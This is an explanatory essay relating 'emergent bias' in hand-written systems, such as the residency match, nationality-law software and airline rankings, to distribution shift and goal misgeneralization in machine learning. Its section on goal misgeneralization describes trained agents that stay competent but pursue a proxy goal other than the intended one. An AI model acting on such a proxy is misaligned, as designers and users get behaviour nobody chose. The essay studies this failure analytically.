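# Emergent bias in deployed systems as an early picture of distribution shift

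## What are emergent bias, distribution shift and goal misgeneralization?

Emergent bias is unfairness in a computer system that appears only in use, when its users or the society around them differ from what its designers assumed. Batya Friedman, a specialist in human-computer interaction, and Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher, set out the idea in "Bias in Computer Systems", a 1996 article in *ACM Transactions on Information Systems* that grew out of a concern with justice. Machine learning researchers concerned with reliability and safety later developed their own terms for systems that fail outside familiar conditions. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a system's training and those it encounters in use. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system stays competent in a new setting but acts as if it had a goal other than the intended one.

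### The 1996 definition of bias

Friedman and Nissenbaum examined 17 computer systems from banking, commerce, computer science, education, medicine and law, including a program that matched medical graduates to hospitals and another that applied British nationality law. When they found bias, they looked for its cause, grouped the causes into categories, and refined the categories by applying them to more cases. Most of their information about the systems came from published literature. Studying cases this way can establish that a kind of bias exists and give it a name, but it can't show how common that kind is.

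In its broadest sense, "bias" means only a slant, so a shopper who passes over bruised fruit is biased against it. Statisticians and machine learning researchers also use the word as a technical term with no moral content. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on the concepts behind algorithmic bias, credits Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 article with keeping that sense apart from the moral one. Friedman and Nissenbaum use the moral sense, defining biased computer systems as those that "systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals or groups of individuals in favor of ...". They consider discrimination unfair when it denies people a good or an opportunity, or gives them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds.

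Friedman and Nissenbaum give the example of an automated credit advisor, a program that helps a lender decide whether to extend credit. They see no bias if the program turns down people who have consistently failed to pay their bills, because a lender has good reason to look at payment records. But the program is biased if it gives poor ratings to applicants with ethnic surnames, because a surname is irrelevant to creditworthiness and the program marks down everyone who has such a name.

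Then they add a random error that corrupts one credit record and lowers the applicant's rating. The applicant happens to have an ethnic surname. The result is unfair to her, but the error could have affected anybody, and if it happened again it would be no more likely to affect her or people like her than anyone else, so the program is prone to error but not biased.

The definition also excludes some systematic errors. During the Gulf War of 1991, a timing error in American air-defence software grew worse the longer the equipment ran, and it contributed to the deaths of 28 soldiers. Friedman and Nissenbaum did not count this error as bias, although it was systematic, because it did not treat one group of people unfairly compared with another. A system can therefore fail predictably, and with terrible results, without being biased in their sense. Many of the failures that machine learning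 researchers study are of this sort.

### Three sources of bias

The article sorts bias by where it comes from:

- **Preexisting bias** is unfairness that existed in society, or in the people who shaped the design, before there was a system, and that they carried into it. A client who writes his own racial prejudice into the specification of loan software is an example, though Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020), in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, stress that such bias mostly enters without anyone intending it.
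- **Technical bias** comes from technical limits or technical choices. A screen may be too small to show all the options at once, or programmers may reuse an algorithm from another context, or force a qualitative human judgement into numbers.
- **Emergent bias** arises in use, when users, knowledge or values differ from those the design assumed.

Emergent bias differs from preexisting and technical bias in when people can detect it. The organisers of a workshop on the framework at CHI '95, a conference on human-computer interaction, held that designers can almost always identify the other two when they create or install a system. Emergent bias, they wrote, "arises only in a context of use with real users", typically some time after the design is complete. They traced it to changes in societal knowledge, in the user population or in cultural values. On this account, a careful review at release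 could correctly find nothing wrong, and the system could still become unfair later without any change to its code.

Friedman and Nissenbaum divide emergent bias into two kinds. One arises from *new societal knowledge* that a system does not or cannot incorporate. Their example is a medical expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules to a patient's details) for people with AIDS. If the program cannot incorporate new discoveries about how to treat patients with certain symptoms, it keeps following its original rules, and its advice to those patients becomes outdated while its advice to others may remain sound.

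The other kind is a *mismatch between users and system design*, where the actual users differ in an important way from those the designers pictured. It has two forms. In the first, the users have *different expertise*. In a neighbourhood where most people cannot read, a bank installs a cash machine that relies heavily on written instructions (the article's example is which way up to insert the card). Most residents can't withdraw money, even though the machine works as its engineers intended.

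In the second form, the users have *different values*. The example is software that teaches mathematics through a game and rewards pupils for competing as individuals. Pupils whose culture discourages competition and prizes cooperation are at a disadvantage that has nothing to do with their ability in mathematics. It would be hard to call the game faulty, because its designers' view of what motivates children may have been accurate for the children they knew.

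Real cases are not always this easy to classify. The CHI '95 workshop discussed computerized punch-card voting, which under-educated voters tended to misunderstand, spoiling their ballots as a result. It classed this as technical bias because of the physical interface and the lengthy written directions. Yet the cash machine counts as emergent bias, even though it had much the same defect and harmed much the same people. The difference is probably in what the designers had reason to expect. An electorate always includes people with little schooling, so the voting system was unfair from its first day, and a review could have caught the problem. The cash machine became unfair when somebody put it in a place its designers had not planned for.

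*Fuck the Algorithm* similarly complains that the 1996 scheme is a good starting point but too coarse for present discussions. It discusses a case that could count as preexisting bias, because society already distributes technology unequally, or as emergent bias, because the designers misjudged what users could do. The complaint is fair. To classify a case as emergent, one has to know what the designers assumed, and inspecting the machine will not fully reveal that, though with hand-written software one can at least ask the people who designed it.

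### Written programs and learned systems

The cash machine, the mathematics game and a rule-based expert system are all written programs, meaning that people set down their rules explicitly. If the credit advisor is a written program, a programmer typed a rule such as "refuse anyone who missed three payments in the past year", which a critic can read and dispute.

The developers of a learned system instead collect examples, and a training procedure fits the system's behaviour to them. To build the credit advisor this way, a bank would gather records of thousands of past loans, each with the borrower's details and a label recording whether the borrower repaid, and let the procedure find a pattern that predicts the label. Nobody writes the rule about missed payments, but the system may learn something like it, along with other regularities that no one at the bank thought of or would recognise.

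Most leading AI systems today are built with deep learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as learning from data instead of hand-written instructions. The system passes its input through layers of connected nodes, and each connection has a strength, or *weight*. During *training*, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the system makes mistakes, to improve its performance. *Deployment* is when developers put the system into real use. They may update it later, but until then the weights usually stay as training left them.

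Some systems learn from a score instead of labelled examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the training procedure strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, the *reward*, and weakens behaviour that earns a low one. The system being trained is often called an *agent* because it takes actions in an environment. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) train simple agents to find an object in a maze. Reaching the object earns a reward of 1 and every other step earns −0.1, so shorter routes score better. Chatbot developers use the same method but base the reward on human judgements, favouring the answers that people prefer. In both cases the reward shapes the system's weights, but developers don't write it into the finished system as an instruction, and an agent that scored well in training may have learned an unintended behaviour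 that happened to earn the same score.

A *distribution* describes which situations occur and how often, including which features tend to occur together. In the distribution behind the learned credit advisor, for example, most of the lender's past applicants might be salaried employees with long-standing addresses, and hardly any might be seasonal workers who move several times a year. This distribution takes over part of the role that the designers' picture of the user played in 1996, but nobody needs to have imagined a user, because the lender may simply have used the records it had.

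### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations developers trained a system on or designed it for and those it encounters in use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the standard assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution as a contract that deployment often breaks. When it does, good results in training give no general guarantee of good results in use.

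A shift can come from a change in the population or a fault in the pipeline that prepares the data (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, 2026). If the lender opens a branch in a farming district, it gets applicants of a kind it has rarely seen. If a software update starts leaving the income field blank, the applicants haven't changed, but the credit advisor receives different inputs. Only the first case resembles the cash machine in the wrong neighbourhood. Researchers also distinguish shifts in the inputs from shifts in the right answers. New knowledge can change the right answers, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains in terms that would fit the AIDS program well.

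*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the large general models now in wide use, defines distribution shift as a mismatch between training and test distributions, which may degrade a model's performance. The definition does not mention fairness or specify whether the errors fall on everyone alike or on one group.

### Goal misgeneralization

A learned system in unfamiliar conditions may break down, or it may stay competent but act as if pursuing a goal other than the intended one. The second failure is called goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call what the designers want the *intended objective* and the goal that best describes what the system does the *behavioral objective*. The two can look identical throughout training if the system has learned to follow a *proxy*, a feature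 or goal that accompanied the intended one in training but may not do so later. For example, an agent may learn to run to the end of a game level because the coin it should collect was always there during training.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Otherwise, the failure is a lack of ability. They emphasise that goal misgeneralization can happen even when the designers specified the task correctly and gave correct feedback throughout training. Their definition concerns only behaviour, so saying that a system "pursues" a goal does not imply that it contains a representation of the goal or anything like a desire for it.

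### Are these the same trouble?

*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a legal article, says that the 1996 notion of emergent bias "almost perfectly captures the risks inherent in machine learning", even if Friedman and Nissenbaum may not have noticed this at the time. Emergent bias resembles distribution shift in that a system that did well under one set of conditions goes wrong under another. Researchers on fairness in machine learning have not made much use of the notion, though. Simon and colleagues report a concern that this literature concentrates on preexisting bias and neglects technical and emergent bias. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) does discuss emergent bias, but as a feedback phenomenon, which is narrower than what Friedman and Nissenbaum described.

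Emergent bias may not match distribution shift and goal misgeneralization so closely. It requires that some people lose out unfairly, while a distribution shift can make a system worse for everybody, or for nobody. The mathematics game also keeps rewarding what its designers chose to reward, even if that suits the pupils badly, whereas an agent that has learned the wrong goal pursues an objective that no designer chose. Its designers may find this out only when the setting changes. The 1996 idea may therefore cover only the cases in which people wrote the rules and the users differed from what those people expected.

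## How did hand-written programs become biased when their users changed?

The best-documented case in Friedman and Nissenbaum's article is the program that assigns American medical graduates to their first hospital jobs. Hospitals used to compete for interns by signing them earlier and earlier, and by 1944 students were committing themselves two years before they started work. Medical schools stopped this by withholding transcripts until an agreed date, but hospitals then began to demand instant answers to their offers. By 1949 the American Hospital Association was rejecting even a 12-hour wait as too long. The economist Alvin Roth (1984), in *The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents*, describes how the medical associations replaced this competition with a central clearinghouse, now the National Resident Matching Program. Students and hospitals rank each other,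 and the clearinghouse uses the rankings to assign students to hospitals. Participation is voluntary, but over 95 percent of eligible students and hospitals took part in the first years.

### How the match worked for single applicants

The procedure adopted in 1951 is equivalent to a series of offers in which nobody has to commit early. Each hospital offers its places to the students it ranks highest. Each student holds the best offer so far and refuses the rest, and hospitals with open places make offers to the next students on their lists. When no hospital has another offer to make, the held offers become jobs. The mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published this method, known as *deferred acceptance*, in 1962, unaware that the clearinghouse had been using an equivalent for ten years.

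With single applicants, deferred acceptance always gives a *stable* matching. Roth (2007), in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, defines a matching as stable if nobody would rather be unmatched than keep their partner, and if there is no *blocking pair*, here a student and a hospital who would both prefer each other to what they have. No blocking pair can arise, because a hospital that ranks a student above someone it hired must have made her an offer first. If she works elsewhere, she refused that offer for something she liked better, so she can't prefer that hospital now.

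Stability matters in a voluntary system because a blocking pair can ignore the match and sign with each other. Roth reports in *The Origins, History, and Design of the Resident Match* that several British regions set up clearinghouses that produced unstable matches. Doctors and hospitals learned to bypass them, and the regions abandoned them, while clearinghouses that produced stable matches survived.

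The designers of the American match assumed that each applicant wanted one job and could rank jobs without regard to where anyone else went. In 1951 this was nearly true, since the great majority of graduates were men. *Matching with Couples* (Kojima, Pathak and Roth, 2013) reports that women made up 8 percent of US medical graduates in 1967–68, 21 percent ten years later and 49 percent in 2008–9. More graduates were marrying each other, and these couples needed two jobs close together.

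### The leading member

In the 1970s the clearinghouse added a special procedure for couples. According to INFORMS's *Market Design* (2022), an account of a lecture by Roth, each partner submitted a separate list of single jobs, and the couple named one partner the "leading member". The leading member went through the match like any single applicant. The clearinghouse then removed every job outside the community where the leading member had been placed from the other partner's list, and matched the other partner to one of the remaining jobs if it could.

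Friedman and Nissenbaum take an example from Roth, in which a couple's first choice is two particular jobs in Boston and their second choice is two particular jobs in New York. In the version below, the couple are Ann and Ben, and Ann is the leading member. The names and rankings are made up. Hospitals B1, B2 and B3 are in Boston, N1 and N2 are in New York, and each has one place.

| Applicant | Ranking of hospitals | Hospital | Ranking of applicants |
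|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | B1, N1 | B1 | Ann, Dora |
| Ben | B2, N2, B3 | B2 | Carl, Ben |
| Carl | B2 | B3 | Ben, Eve |
| Dora | N1, B1 | N1 | Ann, Dora |
| Eve | N2, B3 | N2 | Ben, Eve |

Ann and B1 rank each other first, so Ann goes to B1. Because N2 is in New York, the clearinghouse strikes it from Ben's list, which leaves B2 and B3. B2 prefers Carl, so Ben gets B3, the job he ranked last. Dora gets N1 and Eve gets N2.

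As a couple, however, Ann and Ben rank *pairs* of jobs. Their first choice is (B1, B2), followed by (N1, N2) and then (B1, B3), which is what they got. N1 would rather have Ann than Dora, and N2 would rather have Ben than Eve. The couple and the two New York hospitals would all gain by ignoring the result, so the matching is unstable. A stable matching was available, with Ann at N1, Ben at N2, Carl at B2, Dora at B1 and Eve at B3. Ann and Ben would still prefer (B1, B2), but B2 prefers Carl to Ben.

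Ann could have protected them by putting N1 first, but then they would have lost Boston even in a year when Carl did not apply. No way of using the lists avoids this problem, because they leave out information the clearinghouse needs. Imagine a second couple who submit the same two lists but have family in Boston, and so prefer (B1, B3) to the New York jobs. The old result is stable for them, but the New York one is not. Because both couples' lists are identical, any result the clearinghouse produces from them will be unstable for one couple. INFORMS reports Roth's general point that couples consume pairs of jobs, so an algorithm that uses only preferences for single jobs can't be expected to avoid instability.

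Single applicants did not have this problem, because they could express their preferences with a list of individual jobs. Couples were therefore at a systematic disadvantage, and being married to a classmate is not a reasonable ground for getting a worse job. Roth reports that increasing numbers of couples stayed out of the match and negotiated directly with hospitals, as one would expect if the procedure gave them unstable results. As early as 1973, one observer partly blamed couples for falling participation.

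### How the rule changed

In 1980 Anthony David Elias and Ellen Roy Elias described the drawbacks of the couples procedure in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They proposed letting couples rank pairs of jobs, and the match first allowed this in 1983. Ann and Ben could now rank their choices (B1, B2), (N1, N2), (B1, B3), while the family-minded couple could swap the last two pairs.

This gave the clearinghouse the information it had lacked, but Roth proved that a stable matching may not exist when couples take part. He checked all 24 ways of placing two couples in four hospitals and showed that each is unstable. A smaller example shows why this can happen. Fay wants a job at hospital H1 and Gus wants one at H2, and they will take both jobs or neither. Hugo, who is single, prefers H1 to H2. H1 prefers Fay to Hugo, but H2 prefers Hugo to Gus.

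When Fay has the job at H1 and Gus has the one at H2, Hugo has none, and H2 prefers him to Gus. If Hugo takes Gus's job, Fay leaves with Gus, and Hugo moves up to the vacancy at H1. But H1 prefers Fay to Hugo, and H2 now has room for Gus, so the couple returns and the cycle repeats. This can't happen with single applicants, because none of them gives up a good job over what happened to someone else.

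The match's board commissioned the present algorithm in 1995, after complaints that the previous one favoured hospitals over applicants. *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, by Roth and Peranson, describes the new version, which the match first used in March 1998. Applicants now make the offers. When one member of a couple loses a place and the other withdraws too, the second hospital may have a vacancy after already rejecting applicants who would want it. The algorithm looks for these blocking pairs, in which a hospital and an applicant would both prefer each other to their current match, and fixes them as they arise.

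*Some Things Couples always Wanted to Know about Stable Matchings* (Klaus, Klijn and Massó, 2005) shows that the new algorithm can fail to find a stable matching when one exists. This can happen even when couples' preferences are "responsive", meaning roughly that a better job for one partner is better for the couple if the other's job stays the same.

In practice, failures are rare. Roth and Peranson ran several algorithms on the lists that applicants and hospitals submitted in 1993, 1994 and 1995, and every run found a stable matching. Kojima and colleagues found one in each of nine years of data from a similar match for psychologists. They attribute this to the market having few couples and short applicant lists relative to its size. They prove that the probability that a stable matching exists approaches 1 as the market grows, provided the number of couples grows slowly enough. In simulations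 with at least 2,000 places, where the number of couples equaled the square root of the number of places, a stable matching existed at least 96 percent of the time.

This explanation again depends on who applies. The resident match had roughly 20,000 jobs in the 1990s, and the square root of that is about 141. *Resident Match breaks records for applicants and couples* (Croasdale, 2008) reports that 738 couples entered among 28,737 applicants in 2008. That is about one applicant in twenty, and several times the number of couples that the square-root rule would give. The main reason to trust the repaired match is therefore its record, and the theorem would give little assurance if a third of applicants applied as couples.

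### Nationality law and airline rankings

The match became unfair because a new kind of applicant arrived, but the British Nationality Act Program could become unfair to people who had been there all along. The program, built in the 1980s, expresses the 1981 nationality statute as logical rules and applies them to the facts of a case to reach an answer. One provision makes a child born in the United Kingdom a citizen if either parent is a citizen or is settled there at the time of birth. Friedman and Nissenbaum describe two ways the program could become unfair with its rules unchanged, though these are possibilities and not recorded harms.

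The first is a change in who operates the program. An immigration lawyer can recognise when a case depends on something the rules don't cover, such as a disputed fact, and set the program's answer aside. If an advice centre with no lawyers gives the program to its volunteers, they have little basis for doubting a definite answer. Its mistakes then affect the people who come to the centre, who are likely to be those who can't afford a lawyer.

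Courts can also change how a statute is interpreted. For example, a court might rule that some group of parents who did not previously count as settled now does. Lawyers would hear of the ruling, but the program would keep classing those parents' children as non-citizens until somebody revised it. Checking the rules against the text of the Act would not reveal the problem, because the text would not have changed.

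Their hypothetical example is a reservation system that ranks flights for travel agents, designed for a group of airlines that all fly national routes. The ranking favours trips on a single airline over trips that involve changing to another, which isn't systematically unfair to any airline as long as all of them can offer such trips. Then the owners extend the system to international carriers. An American airline can sell both legs of a journey from Denver to London by way of New York. A British airline that flies only from New York has to rely on another carrier for the first leg, so its trip ranks lower, even if the price, the travel time and the change of planes in New York are the same. Travel agents tend to book from the top of the list, so the British airline loses customers because it can't fly the first leg itself.

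### Hidden faults and faults nobody looked for

The CHI '95 workshop's claim that emergent bias arises only in use is hard to dispute as a claim about harm, since the match can't disadvantage a couple before one applies. But the resident match is poor evidence that emergent bias is harder to detect in advance than the other kinds. Anyone who knew the rule and thought of two doctors who want to live together could work out what happens to Ann and Ben in a few minutes with a pencil, without data from actual couples.

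Friedman and Nissenbaum's account also oversimplifies the case. The 1951 procedure had no provision for couples, and anyone who tested it with a couple would have seen that the partners could be placed in different cities. That fault became a bias when the applicants changed. The designers of the leading-member procedure, however, wrote it for couples, and it was unfair to them from the start. Its bias was therefore technical, by the same reasoning that makes the bias in punch-card voting technical.

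People at the time could find faults of this sort on paper. In 1950–51 the medical associations held a trial run with an earlier algorithm. It would have given some of a hospital's places to second-rank students who had listed the hospital first, before turning to top-rank students who had listed it second. A student who put an unattainable hospital first could therefore lose his second choice as well, even if that hospital had put him in its top rank. Students spotted this before the clearinghouse made any real assignments. Roth relates that W. Hardy Hendren, then at Harvard Medical School, organised a student committee that proposed a different algorithm, and the associations adopted it. The fault the students found would have hurt students like themselves. Probably very few of them were married to a classmate, so they had less reason to look for faults that would hurt couples.

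The word "emergent" therefore covers two kinds of fault that call for different precautions. A fault is *hidden* if nobody could have found it before the system was used, either because the fact that exposes it did not exist yet or because the fault depends on how people will behave. A fault is *unlooked-for* if someone could have found it by testing the rule on an imaginable input, but nobody did.

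The designers could have found both versions of the couples problem if they had looked. Ranking one foreign carrier's flights would have exposed the airline problem. The nationality program's designers could also have anticipated most of its trouble with lay users by asking who else might read the answers. They could not have encoded a ruling that no court had yet given. But they could have expected new rulings and arranged for someone to update the program, even without knowing whom a delay would hurt.

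Today's resident match offers another example of a hidden fault. INFORMS's *Fair Matching Systems Can Still Produce Unequal Outcomes, New Research Finds* (2026) summarises a study of medical students' behaviour in the match. The study found that a system designed to reduce bias and reward honest ranking can still produce unequal outcomes if the people using it don't understand how it works. Tracing the algorithm with honest lists would not reveal this fault, so somebody has to observe what applicants actually do.

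It would be unfair to blame the designers of 1951 too much for what they did not try. Couples are one of four complications that Roth and Peranson say the match had to accommodate as the medical labour market changed. The others are applicants who need a first-year post to go with a second-year one, programs whose unfilled places revert to other programs, and programs that want an even number of residents. A reviewer would have had to think of all of these, along with many others that never came up. Even a reviewer who thought of couples could not have learned from the rule how many would apply, so leaving them for later might have been sensible. The details of the 1951 algorithm did not circulate widely, either. But anyone who had them could have checked what the match would do to a couple who had not yet applied. They could have done this at any time, for instance in the late 1960s, when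 the share of women began to rise.

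## Is emergent bias a kind of distribution shift?

Much of emergent bias is distribution shift, as machine learning researchers define it. But a system can also become unfair while its data stay the same, and some distribution shifts involve no unfairness. Researchers have a notation that separates different kinds of change, such as a court ruling that makes the nationality program outdated and a foreign carrier that joins the airline ranking.

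### The formal kinds of shift

Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, describe each case a system handles with three variables. The inputs x are what the system has to go on, a is the group a person belongs to (by sex or ethnicity, for example), and y is the right answer. For the credit advisor, x might hold an applicant's income and payment history, and y whether she would repay. The distribution p(x, a, y) gives the probability of each combination, and a shift is a difference in it between training and use:

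p_train(x, a, y) ≠ p_use(x, a, y)

To see what has changed, one can split the distribution into factors, reading the upright bar as "given":

p(x, a, y) = p(a) × p(x | a) × p(y | x, a)

The first factor is each group's share of the population. The second describes the inputs that occur within each group, and the third gives the right answer for someone in that group with those inputs. Barrainkua and colleagues name the main kinds of shift as follows:

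- **Demographic shift:** p(a) changes. For example, women make up a larger share of applicants than they did in the training data.
- **Covariate shift:** p(x) changes but p(y | x, a) does not. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input.) Incomes fall across a region, say, but an applicant with a given income and payment history is as likely to repay as before.
- **Label shift:** p(y) changes but p(x | y, a) does not. More borrowers default, though defaulters look the way defaulters always did, and so do those who repay.
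- **Concept shift:** p(y | x, a) changes, so the same input now has a different right answer. Researchers later stretched the term to cover changes in other conditional distributions, but this was its original sense.

Label shift is the least intuitive of these. Suppose that 60 percent of borrowers who default had missed a payment the year before, compared with 10 percent of those who repay. If 5 percent of borrowers default, then among 1,000 borrowers, 30 defaulters and 95 repayers had missed a payment, so a borrower with a missed payment has a 24 percent risk of default. If a recession raises the default rate to 20 percent, the numbers become 120 and 80, and the risk rises to 60 percent. The right prediction for an identical applicant has more than doubled, as it might in a concept shift, but this is label shift because the 60 and 10 percent rates stayed the same. Barrainkua and colleagues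 say that most shifts in practice combine more than one type.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not, so the shift can be harmless. Amos Storkey gives an example in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but not the cancer risk of someone with given smoking habits. A model that predicts the risk correctly at every level of smoking needs no correction.

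Few models are right everywhere, though. Shai Ben-David objects in the same volume that the covariate-shift assumption implies almost nothing by itself. If every case in the training data has the answer 1 and every case in use has the answer 0, the training data are no help, even though the right answer for each case may never have changed. The credit advisor could be in this position with seasonal workers, whose chances of repaying may have been the same all along but who hardly appeared in the lender's records.

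### Where the 1996 examples fit

The programs Friedman and Nissenbaum discuss were written by hand and have no training data, so the designers' assumptions must take the place of the training distribution. The examples can then be classified as follows.

| Source of emergent bias | Example | What changes | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| New societal knowledge | AIDS treatment program | The best treatment for the same symptoms | Concept |
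| Users with different expertise | Cash machine | The share of customers who can't read | Demographic or covariate |
| Operators with different expertise | Nationality program | Who interprets the answer | None needed |
| Users with different values | Mathematics game | What counts as a good outcome | None needed |

Emergent bias from new knowledge is the easiest kind to classify, as concept shift. In the AIDS program, x is a patient's symptoms and y is the best treatment. When researchers find a better treatment for certain symptoms, y changes for patients with those symptoms, even if the mix of patients stays the same. The new treatment was always better, but the answers available to a developer are the ones doctors give, and those have changed. Concept shift also covers changes in the world itself. Barrainkua and colleagues mention illnesses that progress differently because of medication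 or because patients' natural resistance varies.

The cash machine's designers in effect assumed that the share of customers who can't read was close to zero. In the new neighbourhood it is over half. This is a demographic shift if the analyst uses literacy to define the groups being compared, and a covariate shift if the analyst treats it as just another input. Either way, the right answer is unchanged, because whether a customer can read the screen doesn't affect what he wants when he withdraws money. The airline ranking is similar, with the foreign carriers' share rising from zero.

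The nationality program fits less well as an example of distribution shift. When an advice centre's volunteers take over from lawyers, the families, the facts and the correct legal answers can all stay the same, but people use the program's output differently. *Fair Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022), a review of clinical systems, classes this kind of problem as "interaction bias", which includes clinicians trusting a system too much and acting on its inaccurate predictions. It lists distribution shift separately, as "training-serving skew". *The Gold in Bias* (2026), a classification of biases in AI, has a category called use-case bias for models that people apply outside their intended purpose. Even an accurate model can have this bias.

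One could bring the volunteers into the distribution by adding the operator's training to x. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause catastrophe, offers some support for this. It argues that assessments of interactive systems need to cover feedback, permissions and other actors, as well as inputs and answers. But then almost any change in circumstances would count as a distribution shift. Detecting this one would also require a record of the operator, because a comparison of this year's cases with last year's would find no difference.

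### Changed values

Values can enter the mathematics game in two ways. First, the pupils' values are facts about them that affect how they respond. If y is the activity that would teach a pupil the most, the correct y for children who prize cooperation differs from the one the designers had in mind, and this is a distribution shift like the others.

Changes of taste are often concept shifts. Widmer and Kubat point out in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (1996) that Beatles fans and the Depeche Mode generation had different ideas of a fashionable haircut. A program that learned to recognise fashionable haircuts from the first group would face a concept shift if it were used with the second. Barrainkua and colleagues also classify a change in the interests of a recommender system's users as concept shift when it happens for reasons that the system's inputs don't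 capture.

But people also use values to judge outcomes. A school might object to children competing against each other even if their marks improve, and a record of pupils, activities and marks would not contain that judgement. In the notation of Barrainkua and colleagues, developers choose a system by minimising a *loss function*, which sets a penalty for each kind of error, sometimes subject to fairness constraints. The loss function and the constraints are separate from p(x, a, y), so people can change their minds about them while the distribution stays the same.

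The credit advisor shows how this can happen. Suppose the lender counts a bad loan as a loss of 9 units and the refusal of a good borrower as a loss of 1. For an applicant with default risk d, the expected loss is 9d from lending and 1 − d from refusing, so lending is better when 9d is less than 1 − d, or when d is below 10 percent. Now suppose the public comes to think that refusing a good borrower does three times as much harm as lenders had assumed. Lending is then better when 9d is less than 3(1 − d), or when d is below 25 percent. Refusing an applicant with a 20 percent risk was right under the old values but is wrong under the new ones. If many applicants from one group fall between 10 and 25 percent, the old rule has become unfair to that group even though no applicant's circumstances have changed.

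Standards of fairness can change in the same way. Suppose that 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another would repay a loan, and that the system approves exactly those people. It satisfies *equality of opportunity*, which requires equal approval rates among those who deserve approval, because it approves all of them in both groups. It fails *demographic parity*, which requires equal approval rates overall, by 20 percentage points. A country that switches from the first standard to the second will judge the same decisions on the same data to be unfair.

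I don't think we should avoid this conclusion by defining y as the right decision, all things considered. Any change in values would then change y and count as a concept shift, but nobody can observe such a y. The lender's records contain repayments, which would look the same before and after the public changed its mind. To find the shift, someone would have to ask people what they now consider right, just as they would to find a change in values without this definition.

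### Average error and the gap between groups

Even when emergent bias and distribution shift coincide, they direct attention to different numbers. Researchers who study shift usually ask how far a system's average error rises. That average depends on how many people belong to each group:

average error = sum over groups of (group's share × group's error)

Suppose a system makes errors for 5 percent of one group and 30 percent of another. When the second group is 1 percent of users, the average error is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 30 = 5.25 percent. If that group grows to 15 percent of users, the average rises to 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 30 = 8.75 percent. Among 10,000 users, the number of errors in the second group rises from 30 to 450. Someone who monitored only the average would see performance get much worse, but the gap between the groups stays at 25 percentage points. A purely demographic shift can't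 alter that gap, because it changes only how many people are in each group.

This makes it doubtful that the growth of the second group created any bias. If the 25-point gap is unfair, it was already unfair to the first hundred people, and the shift only spread it to more of them. The bias is emergent in the full sense only if the group's share started at zero, as the designers of the cash machine in effect assumed. The average can also mislead when the second group shrinks. If the group falls to 0.1 percent of users, perhaps because people give up on a system that serves them badly, the average error falls to about 5.03 percent and the system appears to have improved, even though those who remain still face a 30 percent error rate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the similar point that, for safety, changes in rare but consequential cases may matter even when aggregate performance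 is stable.

Other shifts do change the gap. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studies changes in the correlation between group and right answer. If the groups' shares and the overall proportion of each answer stay fixed, this correlation is proportional to the difference between the groups in how often the right answer is positive, which for the credit advisor is the difference in repayment rates.

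Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and 60 percent of each would repay. The advisor approves 90 percent of good borrowers and 20 percent of bad ones in both groups, so it approves 62 percent of each group. Then the second group's main employer closes, while the first group prospers. Repayment rates move to 80 percent in the first group and 40 percent in the second, and the correlation between group and repayment rises from 0 to about 0.41. If good and bad borrowers still look as they did to the advisor, it now approves 76 percent of the first group and 48 percent of the second, a gap of 28 percentage points in a system that satisfied demographic parity in training.

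Roh and colleagues simulated the opposite change, in which a correlation is strong in training and weak in use. They consider this the usual direction. The classifiers with the best combinations of accuracy and fairness on the training data no longer had the best possible combinations in use. Training a system to be fair therefore does not guarantee that it will stay fair.

The formula can locate the change and measure the 28-point gap, but it can't determine whether the gap is *bias* in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense. They thought a poor prospect of repayment was a reasonable ground for refusing credit, and the advisor still approves 90 percent of good borrowers in both groups. Someone who thinks the second group should not be penalized for a factory closure will call the gap bias anyway.

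### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

The air-defence failure that Friedman and Nissenbaum exclude from their definition is a clear example of a shift without bias. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after the Patriot battery protecting the air base there did not engage it. The US General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a software problem. According to the report, the army designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, flying at up to about Mach 2. It was supposed to move often and operate for only a few hours at one location. In the Gulf it stood in fixed positions against Scuds, which fly at about Mach 5, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

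After the radar detects a missile, the Patriot's computer predicts where the missile will be next and looks for it only within that area, the *range gate*. The prediction uses the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into a real number with only 24 bits of precision. The conversion lost a little accuracy, and the loss grew with the count. GAO gives these figures:

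| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the target was outside the radar's range gate. At Dhahran the gate was 687 metres from where it should have been, and 28 soldiers died.

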